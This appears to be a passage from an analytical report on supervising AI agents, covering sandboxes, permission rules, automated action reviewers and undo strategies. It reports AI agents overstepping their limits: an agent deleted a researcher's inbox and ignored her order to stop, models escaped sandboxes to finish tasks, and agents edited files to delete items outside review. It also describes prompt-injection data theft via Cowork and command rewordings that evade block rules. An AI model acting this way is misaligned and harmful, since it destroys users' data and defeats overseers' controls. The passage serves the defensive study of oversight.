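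One approach is to let the agent keep the shell but limit which commands it can run. Short lists of approved commands offer less protection than they seem to, because a command that runs the tests will run whatever code they contain, including code the agent just wrote. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents a more careful system, CapScope, for a coding agent that can read, write and edit files and run shell commands. Before the agent opens the project, a model predicts what the task will require, and the software turns the prediction into an upper limit for the whole task. Because the model hasn't seen the project, instructions hidden there can't influence the limit. However, the model also lacks the project's build instructions, so it has to allow more than the task may need or risk blocking the work.

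The employer can instead leave the shell unrestricted and limit what the agent can reach. The agent gets a copy of the project on a machine with no other files and no passwords for the live shop. It can connect only to the service that supplies packages, and its credential lets it save code only to one branch that customers never see. It can then run any command without approval. The worst it can do directly is ruin the copy or save bad code to that branch, and the employer can work this out without reading the commands. This matters even more for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge shell commands. Its desktop agent for them, Claude Cowork, therefore runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders and connections the user has set up.

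Every opening in a sandbox needs the same care as a tool given to the agent. Cowork's network limits allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because the address was on the approved list. Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants every function available there, and it now blocks requests that use an account other than the user's.

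Boundaries can also fail and create new problems. Anthropic reports that its models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to complete a task. The first version of Cowork stopped working whenever its virtual machine failed to start. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, which made this kind of oversight harder while reducing the need for another.

A person still has to review the repaired code before it reaches the shop, because the sandbox contains the agent only while it works, and the code will later run with the shop's own permissions. This review is slow and unreliable; programmers in Dissanayake's study missed most silent defects in finished code. If the fault is in the live customer database, the agent can't fix it from inside the sandbox. It can develop and test the repair on a copy with the customers' details removed, and a person can then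 approve or reject one change to the live database instead of the hundreds of commands used to develop it.

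## Permission rules written in advance

An agent that holds only the permissions its work requires can still misuse them. An AI office assistant that has to send mail could ask an employee to approve every message, but the employee would give many of the same answers day after day. A standing rule is a permission decision made in advance for a class of actions. If the assistant sends colleagues 40 messages a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, a rule that allows all mail within the company saves 20 minutes a day, and it takes only a minute to write.

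Software has to enforce the rule, because a model can disregard an instruction. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

A standing rule treats every action in its class the same way, so it is safe only if those actions have similar consequences. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a review costs 50 cents, one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the reviewer stops half of the harmful ones. Suppose also that a rule would cover 1,000 actions. Among 900 of them, a harmful action would do $100 of damage, and among the other 100 it would do $50,000. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $500. Allowing them all would cost about $255 in expected damage that reviews would have prevented, and $250 of that would come from the 100 dangerous actions. Allowing the 900 and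 reviewing the other 100 would cost only about $55.

### A rule that allows any Python command

According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code user who approves a shell command can also choose not to be asked again, which saves a rule for later sessions in the same project. An asterisk in a rule stands for any text. The rule `git log *` covers only commands that show a project's history, while `git *` covers everything the version-control program git can do, including publishing code.

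Suppose a developer approves a Python script that adds up sales figures, then another that draws a chart, and finally allows every command that begins with `python`. Python is a programming language, so commands that begin with that word can do very different things. The rule also covers a program that erases the project or sends saved passwords to a stranger, and the agent can write that program itself just before running it.

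According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode sets aside permission rules that let the agent run arbitrary code, including rules that allow any shell command. Otherwise, the commands most capable of causing damage would bypass the model that checks the agent's actions. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to set aside will always be incomplete.

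Rules that block commands have a similar weakness if they depend on how the command is worded. A rule against commands that begin with `git push` misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic's documentation warns that these rules are not a security boundary and recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold.

The software can help by suggesting narrower rules. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how one of them, OpenCode, does this. When a user chooses "always allow", OpenCode looks up the command in a dictionary of about 130 commands, which records how many words identify the operation. For git the number is two, so approving a commit produces a rule for `git commit *`, not for all of git. This works when the second word names the operation, but in a Python command the second word is often a file name, which doesn't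 show what the program will do.

### The rules developers write

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for Python or similar languages, which it considers essentially equivalent. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one broad enough to run anything if the last two figures are shares of all users, but only about half did if they are shares of the people with rules.

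About 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or chosen not to be asked again about a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic's documentation recommends turning them off only on isolated machines, and the usage figures don't show how many of these sessions ran on one. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, but it had little reason to exaggerate how widely its customers ignored its advice.

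The security company UpGuard (2026) also found broad rules when it examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. About 14.5% allowed any Python command, 22.2% allowed the command that deletes files, and 19.7% allowed the agent to publish code. Only 1.1% contained a rule that blocked anything. Developers usually keep these files private, so those who publish them may be less careful than most. The shares may be lower than Anthropic's partly because each file covers one project, whereas a user may have several projects and a broad rule in any of them.

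UpGuard also found that 29.0% of the files allowed `find`, a search program that can also delete what it finds or run other commands on it. Under Claude Code's current rules, a general permission for `find` doesn't cover those uses, which still need approval. Anthropic could write this exception only because somebody there knew what else the program could do.

### Yan's experiment with three permission designs

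People who don't work in software may find it easier to write rules about consequences than about commands. To test this, Yan recruited 113 such people in the United States in August 2026 and had them supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent handled mail and appointments in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and the remaining travel tasks in the evening. The user's requests required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven went beyond those requests and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading recent bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

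Each person used one of three designs:

- Approval of each action: 34 people allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- Automated review: for 44 people, a model let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached.
- User-written rules: 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

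| Design | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 s |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 s |
| User-written rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 s |

Rules cut the number of prompts by 39%, but people who used them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, though that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

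The saving in time was small and uncertain. Yan estimates that the rules saved 12.9 seconds compared with approving each action, with a confidence interval from a 46.3-second saving to a 20.6-second loss. Writing the rules took about 31 seconds, so a user who kept them could save about 45 seconds on each later day, worth about 74 cents at the $60 an hour used earlier. But about 1.4 more overreaching actions would run each day, and just one, such as buying a lounge pass, could cost the user $25.

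### Why the rules blocked so little

People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule leaves every decision for later. The 35 people with rules faced 245 overreaching actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts. People approved 133 of those prompts, which accounted for most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

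That is an approval rate of 67%, compared with 40% among people who approved each action. Differences in the prompts the two groups saw can't be the main explanation. Anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, but even counting the automatic outcomes, 60% of all overreaching actions in the group with rules ran. The rarity of overreach doesn't explain the gap either, since overreach made up a larger share of that group's prompts. People who had just written rules may have felt that the system was already protecting them, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

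Some people also approved actions they had earlier said the agent should never take. Everyone had judged example actions before the simulated day. In 56 cases, someone had said the agent should never take a particular overreaching action, but then chose "ask" for its category. When the prompt appeared, they approved the action in 24 of those cases.

The few "never" rules did much better. They blocked 31 overreaching actions and only 11 of 385 required ones. None of the required actions used private information, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked none of them, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". If all 35 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54% of overreach, close to the 59.6% blocked by requiring approval for each action. But people couldn't have known in advance that the task wouldn't require private information, and on another day the user might want the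 agent to check her bank balance.

Yan suggests that software show people examples of the actions a rule would cover and how often "ask" would interrupt them. It could also offer narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular person but asks before messaging anyone new. The four broad categories may have led people to choose "ask", because three of them mixed required and overreaching actions.

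The experiment put no real money or data at stake. It also compared whole designs, so it can't separate the effect of writing rules from the designs' other differences. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among those assigned at random. People reported similarly high control under all three designs, so an employer can't judge a set of rules by how much control its users feel they have.

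A real system would also need software to sort tools into categories, which Yan did by hand for the experiment. In a separate test, a language model labelled 100 tools it hadn't seen before, using their names and descriptions, and its label for the main action matched the human reviewers' for 90 of them. When Yan used the model's labels to simulate "never" rules on a set of 120 tools, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Like MCP's labels, these are fixed for each tool, so they are of little use for a shell.

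### Proposed systems and commercial products

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They identified three common aims:

- Twelve systems try to keep the user's effort low, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language.
- Eleven give rules a precise formal meaning.
- Twelve enforce rules deterministically, so that the same action under the same rule always gets the same answer.

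None of the 21 fully achieves all three, but two come close. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can ask to give an agent access to her calendar for July, and a model turns the request into a permission that she checks before it takes effect. But Michael and Roesner note that AC4A doesn't define its rules formally and relies on each tool's developer to supply the code that enforces them. The other system, PRUDENTIA, has formal rules and deterministic enforcement but keeps asking the user to decide.

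Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Even withdrawing a permission doesn't guarantee that the agent loses the access. In AC4A, for example, another permission can overlap with the one removed.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They found that these products mostly offered either frequent prompts or automatic decisions that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and did not let users approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

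The settings could also mislead. Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when that action was set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder from an earlier session. These products change quickly and the companies don't publish how they work internally, so the details may already be out of date.

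### Predicting what a user would choose

If people rarely commit to a rule, software could try to infer one from their past decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people whether an imaginary assistant should share various personal data with tools. People could answer "always" or "never", or decide for one occasion and have the assistant ask again. As in Yan's experiment, they often left the decision open, and on average only about 45% of their answers were "always" or "never".

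The researchers trained a system to predict those settled answers. It gives a language model the person's earlier decisions and some facts about her, such as her age group and how much she values privacy. It adds recommendations based on people who made similar choices.

The system predicted 85.1% of 7,563 answers correctly. Granting every request would have been right 69% of the time, because people had answered "always" that often. With no past decisions to learn from, the system scored 66.9%, slightly worse than granting every request. A few earlier decisions raised this to 77.7%.

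The full system would have granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. A stricter version that answered only when its confidence was high was right 94.4% of the time but covered just 25.9% of requests. The user would still have to decide the rest, which are presumably harder.

Even perfect predictions would copy people's mistakes. Some requests in the study were for data the tool didn't need, and when people wrongly believed it was necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. The system counts those answers as correct, so it would learn to overshare on their behalf. Salerno and colleagues' warning about software that learns from habitual approvals also applies here.

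### Reusing consent only within stated limits

*Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, a program that reuses a user's approval only for actions within the limits she agreed to. It describes each tool call by four properties: which files or data it uses, where the output goes, whether the data is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. A new call runs automatically if it is no broader than an approved one on any of the four. Otherwise, ConLeash asks the user for approval.

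ConLeash lets the user in the earlier example, who got tired of prompts in a sales folder, choose whether to allow searches of only the current file or of the whole folder. If she chooses the folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of her home folder or an attempt to delete a sales file triggers a new one. She can also write absolute prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending external recipients files from outside the project. ConLeash tracks sensitive data from one step to the next, so it can block the transfer even if the agent has compressed the file first.

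A language model translates each call into the four properties, and a fixed logic program then makes the decision. The translation takes 4.7 seconds per call, which would add almost 16 minutes of waiting to a day with 200 calls. The logic takes only 8 milliseconds, so storing translations for reuse could remove most of the delay.

The researchers replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. They identified 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved, and ConLeash caught 278 of them (95.5%). An ordinary "always allow" setting caught none, and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls using its own definition of a limit. Auto mode looks for dangerous actions, and many calls that exceed an earlier approval are harmless. But in one session, auto mode allowed the agent to delete a folder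 in a different project from the one the user had been working on.

Sixteen people also tried ConLeash on short tasks. They chose "always allow" for 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% when the choice covered a whole tool, and 41.9% of calls ran under an earlier approval. This suggests that people are more willing to approve actions in advance when the approval has clear limits. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred ConLeash and none preferred the alternative, but the study was small and was run by the system's own developers.

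People wrote 48 prohibitions, and ConLeash correctly turned 45 of them into working rules. It couldn't interpret vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". In a larger benchmark, it also failed on some rules that were clear to a person, such as never inviting outsiders to a meeting, because it had no way to tell which addresses belonged to the company.

When an action goes beyond what the user approved but doesn't break a prohibition, the user still has to decide whether to allow it, and the replayed sessions don't show how well she would decide. Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that their "ask" rules sent back to them. If ConLeash's users did the same with the actions they ought to refuse, they would stop only about a third of them, even if ConLeash flagged 95.5%.

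## Review by another model

Standing rules settle the easy cases in advance, but someone still has to judge the rest one at a time. An automated reviewer is a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. It doesn't tire and usually answers within seconds. Whether it lowers the total cost of oversight depends on how much harm it misses and how much work it creates for the people who set it up and check it.

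### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, many of the agent's actions never reach the reviewer, a classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules, except very broad ones, which auto mode sets aside. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except in a few sensitive locations. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

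The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and withholds the tools' results so that instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the classifier. A separate filter scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up, because it doesn't see the tool results. Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs, but adding the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. Removing the user's messages made it block things the user had plainly asked for.

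To save time, the classifier begins with a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions that fail it. In Anthropic's tests from March 2026, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of staff's ordinary tool calls, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But the full process also missed more of the 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, 17% compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

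By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the code repositories already connected to it. It blocks actions such as sending sensitive data elsewhere, deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing a live product and destroying files that existed before the session. A user can add a limit by stating it in conversation, for example "don't push", but the limit may disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. To permit a blocked action, the user has to name what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite a branch's history, because it doesn't name the branch.

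When an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code shows approval prompts again, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. Nobody can answer prompts in an unattended run. Anthropic originally ended such a run when it reached the limit, but now the agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

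### Auto-review in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, and an automated reviewer checks only its requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the main kinds of request: commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders, tool calls that require approval and visits to new websites.

The reviewer is a second Codex agent with a narrower job. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it receives tool results and the first agent's messages to the user, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. This gives it more context but also exposes it to more text that an attacker may have planted. It doesn't receive the first agent's private reasoning.

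When the reviewer denies a request, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by another route. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Answering all 720 requests at 16.3 seconds each, the median for a conventional prompt in Hossain's study, would take a person more than three hours. Answering only the three that reached the user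 would take less than a minute, or about two minutes at the slower pace of people who read a full log.

In tests with invented cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

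### From research preview to default

Auto mode became the normal way to use Claude Code in about half a year. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview for one business plan. Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July and the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same plans.

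By November, auto mode was the default on every Claude Code plan for people working in a terminal or in VS Code, a code editor. Unattended runs still start with manual approval, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. Administrators can turn auto mode off, and users who had chosen another default can keep their choice.

In spring, people had to choose auto mode, and many of them presumably knew why they wanted it. When auto mode is the default, people who have never thought about permissions also rely on the reviewer.

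### Flagged sessions and planted attacks

Apart from the trial with paid testers, Anthropic's main evidence is its comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode did better at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect who they were and what they were doing. Auto mode was still a research preview, and its users had good reason to leave it for risky work. Anthropic recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems, and an engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks each action himself when he works on them. So manual sessions may have offered more chances to do serious damage. Some of the harm in them may also have come from commands that no one saw, because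 users' broad permission rules still apply in manual mode. Session length probably biases the comparison the other way, since auto mode sessions tend to run longer and give an agent more time to do harm.

The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions (invented numbers), serious unrequested harm would have occurred in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the result. Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged each kind of session.

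Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, looked for auto mode's weaknesses more directly. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

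The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was shown. But Anthropic doesn't report whether the new version blocked more legitimate work. Anthropic cautions that the 7% isn't a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find failures.

Anthropic commissioned prompt-injection tests in which all 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed. Little of this result can be credited to the reviewer, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off. The tests show a clearer effect for Auto-review. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, so the reviewer and its sandbox stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

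### When the request is ambiguous

The least favourable results come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. The paper introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches of code. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". Similar jobs belong to other people or other tickets, and a fixed answer key lists which jobs the agent may act on.

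The test used auto mode as it stood in spring 2026, during the research preview, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. According to the answer key, 142 of these went too far, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%). Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate actions. A language model compared the actions with the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

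Part of the 81% comes from actions the classifier never checked. Auto mode lets an agent edit files in the project folder without review because developers can inspect and reverse such edits later. In the test, however, some of these files controlled the simulated jobs and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an item, it often edited the list of items instead, though it wasn't trying to avoid review. Of its 253 actions, 93 were unreviewed edits of this kind, including 51 that went too far.

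The classifier also made many errors on the 160 actions it did check, missing 64 of 91 harmful ones (70.3%) and blocking 22 of 69 legitimate ones (31.9%). It blocked a slightly larger share of the legitimate actions than of the harmful ones, so its decisions on these tasks were no better than chance. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks with newer software, using Claude Code 2.1.311, Codex 0.164.0 and Qwen Code 0.26.1, another coding agent with an automated reviewer. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that went too far, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Claude Code's 54% is lower than the earlier 70.3%, but it is based on only 24 actions, and a different agent proposed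 them.

Yang and colleagues also found out why the reviewers did so badly. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention whose files they were. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the share of these 132 actions that the reviewers missed fell from 67%–92% to 8%–26%, and the reviewers blocked fewer legitimate actions. The agents also improved, proposing no actions that went too far in 384 new runs with the limits stated.

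Using a more capable reviewer did not achieve what that sentence did. With stronger models from the same companies, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

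| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions it allowed | Legitimate actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases of overstepping | 17% | 0.4% of ordinary staff use |
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% of ordinary staff use |
| Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 54% | 37% |

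The first three tests mostly contain actions that are suspicious in themselves, whereas AmPermBench contains actions that are wrong only because of a limit the user didn't state. Ordinary work includes both kinds in unknown proportions, so none of these rates is auto mode's miss rate in ordinary work. Neither study tested people. A person approving the same ambiguous actions would know which files were her own, but might still approve deleting a colleague's file if the prompt showed only its name.

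### The human work that remains

Automated review cuts the time people spend answering prompts, but it adds to the work of setting up permissions. Someone has to tell Claude Code's reviewer which repositories, web domains, storage areas and internal services belong to the company, and which environments need extra protection. OpenAI lets a company write its own review policy and recommends starting from the full default text. If the reviewer keeps receiving mundane requests, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them.

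The companies Vorwerck interviewed still write their own rules. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and some teams at Garner Health adjust how strict the classifier is for their work. Yang's results suggest that users should also state the limits of each task, which takes much less time than answering dozens of prompts. However, the researchers took the sentences stating those limits from the answer key, and a real user might forget a limit or get it wrong.

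People also have to deal with the reviewer's blocks, which occurred in about 10% of sessions at Gusto. Many blocks need no attention because the agent finds another way, but some leave the user to decide whether the reviewer was right. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier invented examples, and the reviewer has Anthropic's March error rates, 10,000 actions produce about 40 mistaken blocks and less than one correct one. Users who learn that nearly every block is a mistake may start overriding blocks without much thought, for the same reasons that people stop reading approval prompts.

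The reviewer also needs checking, and randomly sampling the actions it allows is a poor way to do it. At the same rates, only about one allowed action in 59,000 is harmful. At 16.3 seconds per action, an auditor would read for about 266 hours, on average, before finding one. The more harm the reviewer catches, the longer this takes. Planting known harmful actions, as Apollo did, takes far less time. An employer can also replay recorded requests to the reviewer without running them, as Yang and colleagues did to compare different models on identical actions.

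Auto mode may increase the amount of finished work that people have to review later. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more productive to begin with.

### Whether reviewers make more mistakes as agents can do more

A model reviewer isn't subject to fading attention, which is one of the main reasons to expect a human reviewer's detection rate to fall as an agent's permissions widen. In Anthropic's trial, auto mode's block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted, so extra routine actions shouldn't make it worse at catching harmful ones.

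But an agent permitted to do more can also take new kinds of action, and reviewers handle some kinds much better than others. Codex's reviewer denied 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI also counted attacks that deleted or altered data, the rate dropped to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

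General-purpose tools are a particular problem because the text of a command may not show what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One deployed a project but also overwrote its source code, and the other updated a database but also deleted three of its tables. A person reading the command at a prompt would have had no better chance of noticing the harm. The paper proposes running each command in a sandbox first and giving the reviewer a short report of the effects. With that report, the reviewer blocked both commands. The median decision took 3.2 seconds.

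Ji and colleagues compared requests about test systems with requests about live ones. Auto mode missed somewhat less harm on live systems (74.7%, compared with 88.1% on test systems) but blocked far more legitimate actions (34.8%, compared with 9.2%). Giving the agent access to more important systems mainly meant more mistaken blocks for someone to sort out.

The agent's behaviour may matter more than the reviewer's. In Yang's tests, the three agents proposed an action that went too far in at most 3% of tasks when the user named the exact target, but in 31%, 75% and 31% of tasks when the requests were broadest. A reviewer that misses a fixed share of harmful actions lets more through when the agent proposes more.

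Keeping the reviewer's instructions up to date also takes more work when agents can do more. In March, auto mode had just over 20 default rules about what to block. By November, the documentation listed more than 40, including rules on browsers, shared computing clusters and messages to other people. No published experiment appears to have given the same task to agents with narrow and wide permissions and compared how much their automated reviewers missed.

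### Typical reviewers, careful reviewers and accountability

The case for automated review is strongest when the human reviewer would be tired or hurried. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that the risks of prompt injection and data theft in auto mode are "far lower than the average human reviewer". The trial supports her for obvious dangers, and no published evidence shows ordinary users doing better. But Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

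Using the earlier figures, suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and a person can review them all for $100. If she misses 10% of the harmful actions and the automated reviewer misses 17%, her review is worth its cost only when a harmful action does more than about $71,000 of damage on average. Few reviewers are likely to keep their miss rate that low for long, and most actions can't do that much damage. Some changes to a live database can, and a person's review of those is still well worth its cost.

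Critics of automated review worry that the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots, because both are language models and often come from the same company. In Yang's tests, Qwen Code used the same model for both jobs. Using a different model may not help much. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reports a test in which researchers replaced a checker that used the same model as the agent with one from another company. Serious errors fell by 2.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 10.0 points to a rise of 5.9, so the test doesn't establish whether the switch helped. Yang's results point to another source of shared blind spots, since the agent and the reviewer both lacked information about what the user would allow, which the user can supply but a second model can't.

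Accountability is harder to measure. When a person approves an action, the record shows that someone decided on it. In auto mode, the vendor wrote the default rules, an administrator named the trusted systems and the user accepted the mode, but nobody decided that this particular command should run. The engineer at Gusto who checks sensitive work himself told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens", which is a lot to ask of a user who never saw the command. Manual approval only partly solves this, because someone who has stopped reading the requests can still click to approve them, and the record then shows a decision that person hardly made.

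An employer can still require a person to approve the most important actions. Auto mode prompts the user before any action for which their rules require approval, and a manager at Garner Health has set it not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people on its own. With a similar rule for the office assistant, the employee would approve outgoing mail, and the model would review the shell commands she can't read.

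## Interrupting and undoing instead of approving

An employee who approves each of an AI office assistant's actions spends most of her effort on harmless ones. She could instead let the assistant act and step in only when something goes wrong, either stopping it partway or undoing what it has done. The assistant wouldn't have to wait for her, and she wouldn't have to decide whether to allow harmless actions.

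Undoing harmful actions works only if somebody notices the harm in time and it can be reversed. An employee who notices 80% of harmful actions in time and can fully reverse 60% of those avoids 48% of the damage, about as much as a reviewer who stops half of the harmful actions beforehand. Suppose again that an agent takes 200 actions a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful action does $20,000 of damage and each review costs 50 cents. Approving every action then costs $300 a day, including $200 of missed harm. Relying on undo costs $208 a day plus the time spent on repairs. If nobody notices the damage, or it can't be reversed, the cost is $400 a day.

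### A deleted file, a leaked password and a sent payment

When an agent deletes a file that the company has backed up, an employee can restore it days later if she notices the loss before the backup expires. She can't recover a file that had no other copy, even if she notices immediately.

A leaked password is much harder to deal with, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. The employee can change the password to stop further use, but she can't recover what a thief has already copied. A thief's program may need only seconds to do this, so a review at the end of the day is probably too late.

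A payment falls in between, because the bank may be able to cancel it while it is pending, but afterwards the money may come back only if the recipient cooperates. The employer can allow more time to catch mistakes by having software hold each payment until the next morning. The agent carries on with other work in the meantime, and no money is lost if somebody spots a mistake overnight. Emails can be held in the same way, though a customer who needs an answer now has to wait.

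Widening an agent's environment tends to make damage harder to undo and harder to notice. A company has backups of its own shared drive, but not of a customer's inbox or somebody else's website, and it may not hear about damage there until the owner complains.

### How people interrupt Claude Code

Interruption can prevent only what the agent hasn't done yet. Stopping an agent halfway through deleting 10,000 files saves 5,000 of them, but there is almost no time to stop an email once the agent sends it. An agent may also ignore a typed instruction to stop, as one did while deleting a safety researcher's messages, so software has to enforce the stop.

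Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code in the months before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

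Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Users rarely need to interrupt the agent when they approve every action, but once they let it run, they step in when it goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users watch routine actions less closely and focus more on the moments when the agent needs correcting.

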